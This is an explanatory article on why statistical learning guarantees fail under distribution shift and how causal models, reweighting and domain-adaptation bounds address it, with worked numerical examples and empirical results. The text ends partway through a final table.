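# Why learning guarantees fail under distribution shift, and how causal knowledge can make predictions robust

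## The i.i.d. assumption, causal models and kinds of shift

Machine learning systems learn to predict from past examples, such as a hospital's records of who developed heart failure or a bank's records of who repaid a loan. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when such learning succeeds. Its central results guarantee that a model that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones, provided that the model comes from a family that is not too flexible for the number of training examples, and that old and new examples come from the same probability distribution. In practice the distribution often changes, because hospitals replace their scanners, customers change their habits, or people act on predictions and so alter the situation the model learned from. Such a change is called distribution shift, and a model can fail under it however well it scored before.

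A change in the world usually alters some of the processes that produce the data and leaves others unchanged. Researchers in causal inference, the study of causes and effects through data, have therefore proposed building predictors on the unchanged processes, using knowledge of how each part of the data is produced.

### Risk, training and the test set

A supervised learner gets pairs of an input X and an outcome Y, for instance a patient's test results together with whether the patient has heart failure. From these it must produce a function f that gives the outcome for patients it has not seen. A loss function scores each prediction, most simply with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probabilities of all combinations of inputs and outcome, and the risk of f is its average loss over that distribution:

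R(f) = E[ loss(Y, f(X)) ], with the average taken over P(X, Y).

Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute the risk. The usual substitute is the training loss, the average of the same losses over the m examples at hand, and the usual procedure is to pick the function with the smallest training loss from some family of functions. That can go wrong, because a flexible enough family contains a function that reproduces any set of examples, noise included. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From statistical to causal learning*, give a standard guarantee against this. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the family satisfies

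risk ≤ training loss + √( [h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m ).

Here h, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can split into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can do this for three suitably placed points but not for any four, so their h is 3. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.06. So, with 95% confidence, a line that misclassifies 10% of its training examples will misclassify at most about 16% of new ones.

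For large neural networks, bounds of this kind are usually too loose to be useful, so practitioners rely on a held-out test set. They fit the model on some of the examples and measure its average loss on the rest. Because the test examples played no part in the choice of f, this average is an unbiased estimate of the risk. It is also fairly precise. For example, if a model errs on 5% of 1,000 test examples, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points.

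Both the bound and the test score assume that examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Independent" means that each example is drawn separately and gives no information about the others. Ten X-rays of the same patient violate this assumption, and a test set that shares patients with the training set will make a model look better than it is. "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same distribution P, including the cases on which the model is later used. Randomly splitting one hospital's records gives the training and test data the same distribution, but it doesn't ensure that records from another hospital will follow that distribution.

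### Storks and births

In *Storks Deliver Babies (p= 0.008)* (2000), Robert Matthews compared stork numbers with births across European countries and found a correlation of 0.62, according to Priceonomics. If the two were unrelated, a correlation that strong would turn up about once in 125 tries. Matthews used total births rather than births per head, and large countries had more births and more storks. De Econometrist's *Do storks deliver babies?* repeats the regression on his 17 countries, and the stork effect is no longer statistically significant when land area is included.

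The stork count still predicts births reasonably well, so anyone who learns that a European country has many storks should guess that it has many births. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, imagine politicians who ask whether more storks would boost the birth rate. Their question concerns an intervention, a change to how some variable comes about, which the i.i.d. assumption does not cover. The link between storks and births is a spurious correlation, meaning that it helps a predictor in training but does not hold in some environments of interest. An environment is any setting with its own joint distribution, such as a country, a hospital or a year.

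Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the same point with invented data on two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait. One gene directly causes the trait, while the other only shares a cause with it. Both are useful predictors as long as nobody intervenes, but knocking out the causal gene weakens the trait, while knocking out the other has no effect on it.

### Structural causal models and interventions

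A structural causal model supplies the information that a correlation lacks. It has one equation per variable,

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

in which PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ and Uᵢ for noise, meaning everything else that affects it. The sign := marks an assignment. The right side produces the left, and solving the equation backwards, as in ordinary algebra, would lose that meaning. An arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, which in the standard case contains no loops. The standard case also has noise terms that are independent of one another. This rules out hidden confounders, unobserved common causes that make two variables correlate. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, call it a strong assumption, and in medical or social data it will often be false.

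Where it holds, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, namely that variable's distribution given its direct causes:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ).

Each factor describes a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes and noise. If land area A drives both stork numbers S and births B, the product is P(A) P(S | A) P(B | A).

An intervention replaces one or more factors and leaves the rest. Suppose somebody forces Xᵢ to the value x, which Judea Pearl's notation writes as do(Xᵢ := x). The factor for Xᵢ then drops out, and the other variables follow

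∏ P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ), over all j ≠ i, with Xᵢ fixed at x wherever it appears.

This is the truncated factorisation; some authors call it the g-computation formula or the manipulation theorem.

Some made-up numbers for the storks illustrate this. Suppose half of all countries are large, 80% of large countries and 20% of small ones have many storks, and 90% of large countries and 10% of small ones have many births. Then 80% of the countries with many storks are large, so their chance of many births is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Now suppose storks are released until every country has many. The factor P(S | A) disappears, a high stork count no longer indicates a large country, and the chance of many births is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, the same as across all countries before the release. A predictor that had learned the 74% would now predict it for every country.

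Most real changes are gentler than this. A hunting ban, for example, changes how many storks a given area supports without fixing the number, so it replaces P(S | A) with a different conditional distribution. Perry and colleagues define environments this way, with each one replacing a subset of a common model's mechanisms and keeping the rest.

Data on two variables alone cannot determine which causal graph is right. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third variable might drive both, and any joint distribution of storks and births that fits one of these explanations also fits the other two. The causal model therefore contains more information than the statistical one, and that information has to come from background knowledge, further variables, experiments, or a comparison of environments.

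### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

The principle of independent causal mechanisms is the claim that real changes affect the factors separately. This is a claim about the world and does not follow from the algebra. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state it, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about another.

Altitude influences the average temperature at a weather station. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it. A predictor of temperature from altitude should therefore carry over from one country to the other. If we instead factorise the joint distribution into the distribution of temperature and the distribution of altitude given temperature, neither factor carries over. Perry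 and colleagues prove the general result for two variables. If X₁ causes X₂ and either P(X₁) or P(X₂ | X₁) changes, then P(X₂) and P(X₁ | X₂) both change, barring exact cancellations. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) illustrates the asymmetry with a ball track, where only contrived actions would change the distribution of the effect while preserving the distribution of the cause given the effect.

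The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis adds to this principle the bolder claim that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms, not all of them at once. Authors differ on how few. Perry and colleagues require only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that any given mechanism differs between two environments with a probability above zero and below one half. Independence does not imply sparsity, since ten mechanisms can all change for ten unrelated reasons, as may well happen between two hospitals on different continents. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity is a hypothesis and is hard to verify.

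Hidden variables also make it harder to tell which mechanism changed. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* distinguishes a shift in a variable's own mechanism from the shift an analyst observes when a confounder is missing from the data or the data cover only a selected group. In the stork example, suppose a tenth of the countries are large instead of half, and nobody records land area. The chance of many births given many storks then falls from 74% to about 35%, although storks and births both depend on area exactly as before.

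### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Much of the machine learning literature classifies shifts without a causal graph, according to which factor changes when the joint distribution is written as P(X) P(Y | X) or P(Y) P(X | Y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found that the same term was being used for incompatible things, and proposed definitions that take the causal direction into account.

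In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. This is the natural case when the inputs cause the outcome. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. If the mechanism that produces the outcome is independent of the distribution of inputs, a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y | X). Schölkopf and colleagues warned in 2012 that the fitted model may still need work, because learning from finite data tends to favour a simple function that fits well where training inputs were common, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

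Label shift, or prior probability shift, means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. It suits problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, which are then called anti-causal features. For example, a disease produces symptoms, and a writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. Under label shift, P(Y | X) changes. Suppose 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a symptom. When 10% of the population is ill, half of those with the symptom have the disease. When 1% is ill, only about 8% of them do, even though the symptom is as common as before within each group. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the prediction with Bayes' rule.

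Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it according to causal direction. Where inputs cause the outcome, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same; where the outcome causes the inputs, P(X | Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that concept shift can occur when classes are defined relative to a frame of reference, as "high income" is. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), reweighting and similar techniques can often partly correct covariate and label shift, but neither standard transfer learning nor conventional domain adaptation can guarantee that a model generalises under concept shift. That paper defines concept shift as any change in P(Y | X), which would also include label shift, as the symptom example shows. Distinguishing the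 two requires the causal direction. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve when both factors of the causal split change together.

### The claim of 2021

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that interventions change the joint distribution, so the classical guarantees of statistical learning no longer apply. These interventions can be unintended, such as drifting tastes or a mismatch between carefully controlled training data and deployment conditions. They argue that learning about interventions may make it possible to train predictors that are robust to naturally occurring shifts. They also write that prediction under shift "should not be reduced to just the accuracy on a test set", because people who base decisions on a model need its predictions to hold when conditions change.

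Learning guarantees lapse under distribution shift almost as a matter of logic, because a theorem gives no assurance when its premise is false, though the model may still happen to do well. Causal learning may produce robust predictors, but whether it does is an empirical question.

The same paper ranks types of model by the questions they can be used to answer. Physical models rank highest, and are usually differential equations that give the rate of change of every quantity in a system. Statistical models rank lowest because they describe only associations. Causal graphical models rank in between. They consist of a causal graph and its conditional distributions, without the equations of a structural causal model.

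| What the model can do | Physical | Structural causal | Causal graphical | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict on i.i.d. data | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Predict under shift or intervention | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Answer counterfactual questions | yes | yes | no | no |
| Give physical insight | yes | ? | ? | no |
| Be learned from data | ? | ? | ? | yes |

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a patient would have had heart failure if they had taken up exercise a year earlier. Answering it requires the noise term for that patient, which is why the equations matter. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use the example Y := 3X + U, where U varies around zero. If we observe X = 2 and Y = 6.5, then U was 0.5, so with X = 1 this case would have had Y = 3.5. The conditional distributions give only the spread of outcomes at X = 1, centred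 on 3.

The table's "yes" for causal models under shift omits some conditions. The model has to be correct, and its user has to know or find out which mechanisms changed and, if the outcome's own mechanism changed, what replaced it. The "no" for statistical models is a little harsh as a description of practice, because covariate shift leaves P(Y | X) intact and Bayes' rule can correct for label shift, although choosing between those two corrections already requires an assumption about what causes what. Much of the practical difficulty lies in learning causal models from data, which the last row marks with question marks. Passive data are enough to fit a statistical model, but learning causal relations often requires data from several environments or the ability to intervene, as Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper.

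## Why learning guarantees lapse when the joint distribution changes

### The guarantee and the step that needs one distribution

A held-out test score comes with a guarantee of its own, simpler than the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound. Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the n held-out examples are i.i.d. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss on those examples differs from the risk by ε or more with probability at most

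2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. So with 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. The inequality doesn't depend on the kind of model or on what the distribution looks like.

For the training loss, *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) proves a uniform bound, which covers every model in the class at once, as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound does. If each of the k models in the class is allowed a failure probability of δ/k, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ, and the margin grows only to √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n). For 500 models and 10,000 examples, the margin is 2.2 points instead of 1.4. But a 100-megabyte network has 800 million bits, and therefore 2 to the power of 800 million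 possible settings. Sutherland calculates that the bound would require about 28 billion examples to ensure, with even 50% confidence, that the trained network's error is within 20 points of the best setting's.

Both arguments contain the same step. The loss on a single example is a random quantity, and its expected value is the average loss over whatever distribution produced that example. Hoeffding's inequality places the average of n such losses close to this expected value. The proof then substitutes the word "risk" for "expected value", which is correct only if the model will face the distribution that produced the examples. Suppose instead that the examples come from P and the model goes to work on Q. The inequality still holds, but it now places the score close to the risk under P, and

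risk under Q = risk under P + (risk under Q − risk under P).

More examples make the score a more precise estimate of the first term, but they don't change the difference in brackets. That difference can be anywhere from -1 to 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1, and it has no upper limit when losses are unbounded.

### A worked example

Three variables are enough to show how large the difference can get. Let C be a cause of the outcome Y, and let E be an effect of Y:

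C := N₁, Y := C + N₂, E := aY + N₃,

where the three noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Y might be the severity of an infection, C the patient's exposure to it and E a blood marker, with a depending on how the laboratory measures the marker.

In training, a = 1, so C and E are equally noisy readings of Y, since C differs from Y by N₂ and E differs from Y by N₃. The best predictor is their average, (C + E)/2. Its error is (N₂ − N₃)/2, so its mean squared error is 0.5. For any other value of a, the same predictor has error [(1 − a)C + (2 − a)N₂ − N₃]/2 and mean squared error [(1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 1]/4.

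| Environment | Mean squared error of (C + E)/2 |
|---|---|
| a = 1 (training) | 0.5 |
| a = 1.5 | 0.375 |
| a = 0 | 1.5 |
| a = −1 | 3.5 |
| E set to e by intervention | 1.25 + 0.25e² |

At a = −1 the trained predictor does worse than guessing zero for every patient, which has an error of 2. A predictor that used only C would have an error of 1 in every row. In the last row somebody sets the marker directly, perhaps with a drug, so it no longer carries information about Y. The error is 26.25 at e = 10 and keeps growing with e. Schölkopf and colleagues remarked in their 2021 paper that interventions can make a statistical model's predictions arbitrarily inaccurate, and this is about the smallest model in which that happens. A shift can also help. At a = 1.5 the marker responds more strongly to the disease, and the old predictor does better than it did in training.

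More data from the training environment does not help. A test set of 10,000 patients with a = 1 will give an error of about 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.007, and a larger test set will only estimate the same error more precisely. A larger training set brings the fitted model closer to (C + E)/2, whose error is 3.5 if a turns out to be −1. The best predictor in that environment is (C − E)/2, which has an error of 0.5, but it cannot be learned from patients with a = 1, however many there are.

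### Reweighting the training data

Learning theory does have something to offer beyond the i.i.d. case. The literature calls the training environment the source and the environment of use the target. The standard remedy for covariate shift, importance weighting, gives more weight to the source examples that resemble target cases. If the inputs have density p(x) in the source and q(x) in the target, and the outcome has the same distribution given the inputs in both, then

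target risk = source average of w(x) × loss, where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The weighting works because the p(x) in the source average cancels the p(x) in the weight. Under covariate shift, the plain average of training losses is a biased estimate of the target risk, and the weights remove the bias (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*).

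Suppose 80% of patients in the source hospital and 20% in the target hospital are under 60, and a model errs on 5% of the younger patients and 15% of the older ones. Its error in the source is 7%. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for younger patients and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for older ones, so the weighted average error in the source is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 15% = 13%, which equals the error in the target.

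If the source hospital had no patients over 60, the ratio would be infinite for them and there would be no examples to apply it to. Reweighting therefore needs overlapping support, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. Overlap is not enough, because large weights make the average noisy. As a rule of thumb, n weighted examples are equivalent to about n/w unweighted ones, where w is the average squared weight. In the hospital example w is 3.25, so 10,000 patients are equivalent to about 3,100. If the source and target inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and μ, they overlap everywhere, but w is exp(μ²). This is 2.7 for μ = 1 and about 8,100 for μ = 3, which makes 10,000 examples equivalent to roughly one.

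Cortes, Mansour and Mohri's *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* gives guarantees for unbounded weights, provided this average squared weight is finite, and also identifies simple cases in which weighting fails. In practice nobody knows the ratio, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled inputs, which have no recorded outcomes. They first estimate the ratio of the target to a mixture of source and target, because that ratio can't exceed a fixed limit, then cap the estimate and convert it back to the original ratio. Their guarantee needs a slightly stronger condition on the weights, and the number of unlabelled inputs has to grow with the labelled sample.

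A milder correction raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 is ordinary training and a power of 1 is the full correction. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice in between as a trade-off between correcting the shift and inflating the variance. Sometimes no correction is apparently best. In the simulations of *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), an estimator fitted to the source without weights could beat the weighted ones, even when the weights used the true ratio. This can happen because, under covariate shift, the best prediction for a given input is the same in source and target, so a model flexible enough to learn it has no bias for the weights to remove.

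For the same reason, reweighting does not help in the example with C, Y and E. A change in a alters the distribution of Y given C and E, so this is not covariate shift. Weights that depend on C and E change how much each pair of values counts, but (C + E)/2 is still the best prediction for every pair under the training distribution. The weighted fit therefore gives the same predictor, with the same error of 3.5 when a = −1.

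### Bounding the target error by a distance

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do without the assumption that the outcome keeps its distribution given the inputs. They consider a class H of classifiers with two possible outputs, and prove that every f in H satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The distance d compares the inputs of the two environments. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs of classifiers in H, is ½d, so ½d lies between 0 and 1. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in H can reach, and f* is the classifier that reaches it.

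The proof bounds the target error of f in three steps. On the target, the error rate of f is at most the error rate of f* plus the rate at which f and f* disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source, by the definition of d. On the source, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these steps shows that the target error of f is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of f* in both environments.

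One can estimate the distance without target labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the distance. Estimating the distance from samples also adds a sizeable term to the bound. For classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line, the theorem's formula puts this term at about 32 percentage points, given 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each environment and 95% confidence.

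The joint error λ depends on how often classifiers err in the target, which nobody can measure without target labels. Someone with plenty of target labels could measure the error of f directly and would not need the bound. Users of the bound therefore assume that λ is small, on the grounds that some good rule for both environments should exist.

That assumption can fail undetected. Many methods of domain adaptation, the field that adapts models from a source to a target, learn a new representation of the inputs in which the two environments look alike, while keeping the source error low. This in effect shrinks the first two terms of the bound. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this approach fails completely. Source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0 and have outcome 1 above −½. Target inputs lie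 evenly between 1 and 2 and have outcome 1 below 1½. The rule "1 between −½ and 1½" is right everywhere, so λ = 0. A representation that shifts the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so the distance between them is zero. But outcome 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target, so any prediction that is right in one environment is wrong in the other. A classifier with no source error therefore gets every target case wrong. The alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1, and this cannot be detected from the source labels and the unlabelled target inputs.

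Zhao and colleagues also prove that aligned representations force errors whenever the outcome is more common in one environment than in the other. Suppose 30% of patients are ill in one hospital and 10% in another, and a representation makes the two sets of patients look exactly alike. Any classifier built on it then predicts illness equally often in both hospitals. If it predicts illness for 10% of patients, it fails to detect illness in at least 20% of the first hospital's patients. Whatever share of patients it predicts to be ill, the two hospitals' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points.

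### Two worlds with the same data

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learner with labelled examples from the source and only unlabelled ones from the target can avoid these terms. The proof uses threshold classifiers, which predict 1 below some point and 0 at or above it.

Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided by closely spaced, numbered marks. Source inputs fall only on odd marks, and all have outcome 0. Target inputs fall only on even marks, whose outcomes are all 1 in one possible world and all 0 in another. A learner receives the same labelled and unlabelled data in both worlds, so it cannot tell which one it is in. Any prediction it makes at an even mark is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its target error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so in at least one world it errs at least half the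 time, however many examples it has.

Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no mark occurs in both environments, so no mark can have two different outcome distributions. The distance between the environments is also tiny, because thresholds can hardly separate alternating marks. The two worlds differ only in λ, which is close to 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

A second construction has a large distance and a small λ. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with outcome 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and outcome 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which is wrong for 10% of source cases, all of them above 0.9. If the target outcomes are 1, as in the source, this classifier gets every target case wrong, while reweighting concentrates on the source examples above 0.9 and gets every case right. If the target outcomes are 0,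 the plain classifier is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. The relation between inputs and outcome has then changed, which violates the assumption behind reweighting, but the learner can't detect this from unlabelled target inputs. To prove their other theorem, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues place source and target inputs on alternate marks between 0.9 and 1. Covariate shift then holds whether the target outcomes are 0 or 1, and the learner still can't tell which they are.

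By the bound, a small distance and a small λ are together enough for learning. Covariate shift, the assumption people most often make, can't replace either condition, and it adds nothing when both hold.

The example of the alternating marks depends on source and target having no inputs in common. If they shared their inputs, a learner would eventually see the outcome at each of them, and reweighting would work. According to the paper, though, real input spaces are far larger than any sample, so hardly any exact input turns up in both samples; two patients rarely have identical records. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the input space grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much easier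 to obtain. It is implausible, however, that outcomes would flip from each mark to the next. A learner who may assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes can rule out the first world, but that assumption is about the target, and no theorem about the source establishes it.

### Large shifts with a simple structure

The distance bound also has the opposite weakness, in that it can be uninformative even when a good predictor is available. Suppose a = 1 in the example with C, Y and E, and the task is to predict whether Y is positive. Let H contain every straight-line rule in C and E. The rule in H that does best on the training data predicts that Y has the same sign as C + E, and it is wrong in 17% of cases. Suppose someone then sets E to 10. In training, E has a standard deviation of 1.7 and almost never exceeds 8, so the rule "E is above 8" separates the two environments almost perfectly.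 ½d is therefore almost 1, and the bound on the error of every rule in H exceeds 100%.

The warning is justified for the sign of C + E, which now always predicts a positive Y and is wrong in half the cases. The bound is just as uninformative for the sign of C, even though that rule errs on 25% of cases both before and after the intervention, which touched neither C nor Y. The distance measures how far the inputs have moved, whether or not the movement is related to the outcome. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that distance-based guarantees can be vacuous when a shift is large but structurally constrained, as it is here. Somebody who knew that only E had changed could restrict H to rules that use only C. The distance would then be zero, but the bound would still be 25% + 0 + 50% = 75%, because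 λ includes the unavoidable errors of both environments.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, try to get a usable number without that knowledge. They accept that no bound is possible without assumptions, but argue that the true outcomes are never the worst possible for a given model, since otherwise models would score 0% in new environments. So they drop the comparison over all pairs of classifiers and look at one trained model. They search for a simple "critic", a second classifier that agrees with the model on source inputs as far as possible and disagrees with it on target inputs as far as possible. The bound is then

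target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source),

plus a margin for sampling. It rests on the assumption that the true outcomes don't open up a larger gap than the critic does.

On 11 image datasets with various shifts, one version of this bound held in 99% of cases, while four earlier methods that estimate target accuracy gave a figure at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30%. However, the bound was further from the true error on average, by 15 percentage points against 7 to 11 for the earlier methods. For models trained to make source and target look alike, it held in only 75% of cases, because such training suppresses the disagreement that the critic is meant to find. The empirical record is good, but Rosenfeld and Garg note that their assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the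 bound will hold under a new kind of shift. The search for the critic can also underestimate the gap, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that this produces a tighter bound that may be invalid.

Even a valid critic bound can be far above the model's true error when the shift has a simple structure. The model that predicts the sign of C and a critic that predicts the sign of C + 0.2E agree on 93% of training cases, but on only 52% of cases once E is fixed at 10. The bound is therefore at least 65%, although the model's error is still 25%. The critic disagrees with the model only because it uses E, and ruling it out requires knowing that setting E does not affect Y.

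## What a test score shows about performance under shift

Theory gives bounds on how far accuracy can fall in a new environment. Measurements are needed to find out how far it actually falls, and whether the better model in one environment is also the better one in the next.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

In the example with C, Y and E, any two teams with enough patients would arrive at the same predictor, and both would fail in the same way once the value of a changed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described failures that differ from one training run to the next. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with nearly the same risk on the training distribution. These predictors have nearly the same held-out score, so which one the procedure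 returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that fixes a network's random starting values.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. Suppose each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. It is 0.2 both when β = 0.4 and D = 5 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20, so the two settings fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and about 48% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on which initial value of D they used for the fitting.

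They then trained the image classifier ResNet-50 50 times on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, changing only the seed. They did the same with 30 runs of BiT, a larger network pretrained on more images, varying only how its final training stage started. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the standard test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings. Each entry below gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

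| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 runs is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on the standard test. Still, pixelation lowers accuracy by about 56 points on average, and most of that drop is common to all runs. The best of 50 seeds would typically lose only about five points less than average.

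Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that a predictor can use any one of a cluster to represent the rest, whether or not it is the one that affects the eye. The predictors differed only in which variants they used from each cluster. They did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so choosing the best predictor on the British data would have been almost no help in finding a good one for the other group.

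### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from the training distribution and on data from another distribution. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models lay close to a straight line for many shifts.

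One set of 1,060 models was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set accounted for 99.7% of the variation in their accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a later collection that closely followed the original procedure. For satellite images taken several years after the training images, the figure was 98.4%, even though that comparison used only each model's accuracy in its worst region. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 88% among pretrained models and 54% among models trained from scratch. In CIFAR-10 and several other cases, models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies when they were given more training data, longer training or different settings.

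These percentages refer to accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point where the standard normal cumulative distribution equals it. An accuracy of 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the scale spreads out differences near 100%. The lines generally ran below the diagonal, which means that models did worse under the shift by a predictable amount. The distance bounds of learning theory allow such a drop but don't explain why the two accuracies are so closely related.

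Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line appears. The outcome Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are Yμ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. The new environment multiplies μ by α, adds to it a vector βΔ of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by γ. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/σ in training. In the new environment it has

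(α/γ) × training probit + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen beforehand. The second term therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, leaving a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, an accuracy of 95% falls to about 87.5%, and 99% falls to about 95%.

If models' accuracy in the new environment rises linearly with their test scores, the model with the best test score is also the best choice for that environment. But predicting its accuracy there requires the slope of the line, and estimating the slope takes labelled data from that environment.

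The line is compatible with the scatter among seeds. BiT beats ResNet-50 in every row of the table above, as the line would suggest. Among 50 runs whose test scores differ by about a tenth of a point, the line predicts almost no difference in performance under shift, so which run does better depends on other differences between them.

### Exceptions and reversals

The clearest exception that Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, with test images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. This may be partly because many images come from the same slide or hospital and resemble one another, so the test set contains less independent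 information than the same number of unrelated images would. The out-of-distribution results also became more variable when the researchers filled a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few images.

Random noise added to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the relation, and test accuracy then accounted for only 44% of the variation. Noise with the same pattern of variances and correlations as the images raised this to 93%. The Gaussian model predicts such a difference, since it yields a line when the shift multiplies the whole covariance of the data by one factor, as the second kind of noise does.

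That model also assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. D'Amour and colleagues study, in theory and simulation, shifts that depend on the classifier. A small shift constructed against one particular network triples its error but hardly affects a second network with the same risk in training.

A spurious correlation also violates the assumption that the shift multiplies the whole signal by one positive number. Suppose there are only two inputs, each equal to Y plus standard normal noise, and only the second input's relationship to Y changes with the environment. A classifier predicts the sign of x₁ + wx₂, so w measures how much it relies on the second input.

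| Reliance w | Training environment | Second link halved | Second link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
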